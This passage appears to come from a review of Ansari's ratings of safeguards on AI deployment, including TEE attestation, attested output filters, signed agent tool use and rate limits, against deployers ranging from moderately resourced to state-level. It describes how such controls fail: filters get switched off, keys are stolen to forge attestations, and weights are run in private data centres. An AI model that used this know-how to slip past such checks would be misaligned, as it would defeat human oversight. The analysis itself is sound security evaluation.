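A second person rated how ready seven of the controls were, agreeing with Ansari on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. This makes the readiness ratings somewhat more credible, but it didn't cover the ratings of the controls against adversaries.

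Attestation helps most against deployers with moderate resources. Ansari rates TEE attestation as adequate against them and output filters as inadequate. An attested filter combines the two, so a deployer who switches it off cannot produce a valid proof. This works only if someone demands the proof and refuses service or access to the weights without it.

Ansari rates none of the controls as adequate against a state-level deployer, and only three as partial: TEE attestation, cryptographic signatures on an agent's use of tools, and rate limits. A state might break into the systems that hold the signing keys and forge attestations and signatures. Ansari gives rate limits partial credit because a deployer still needs a commercial platform to operate at large scale. That seems generous, since a state with enough chips can run downloaded weights in its own data centres, where no provider can limit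 its requests.
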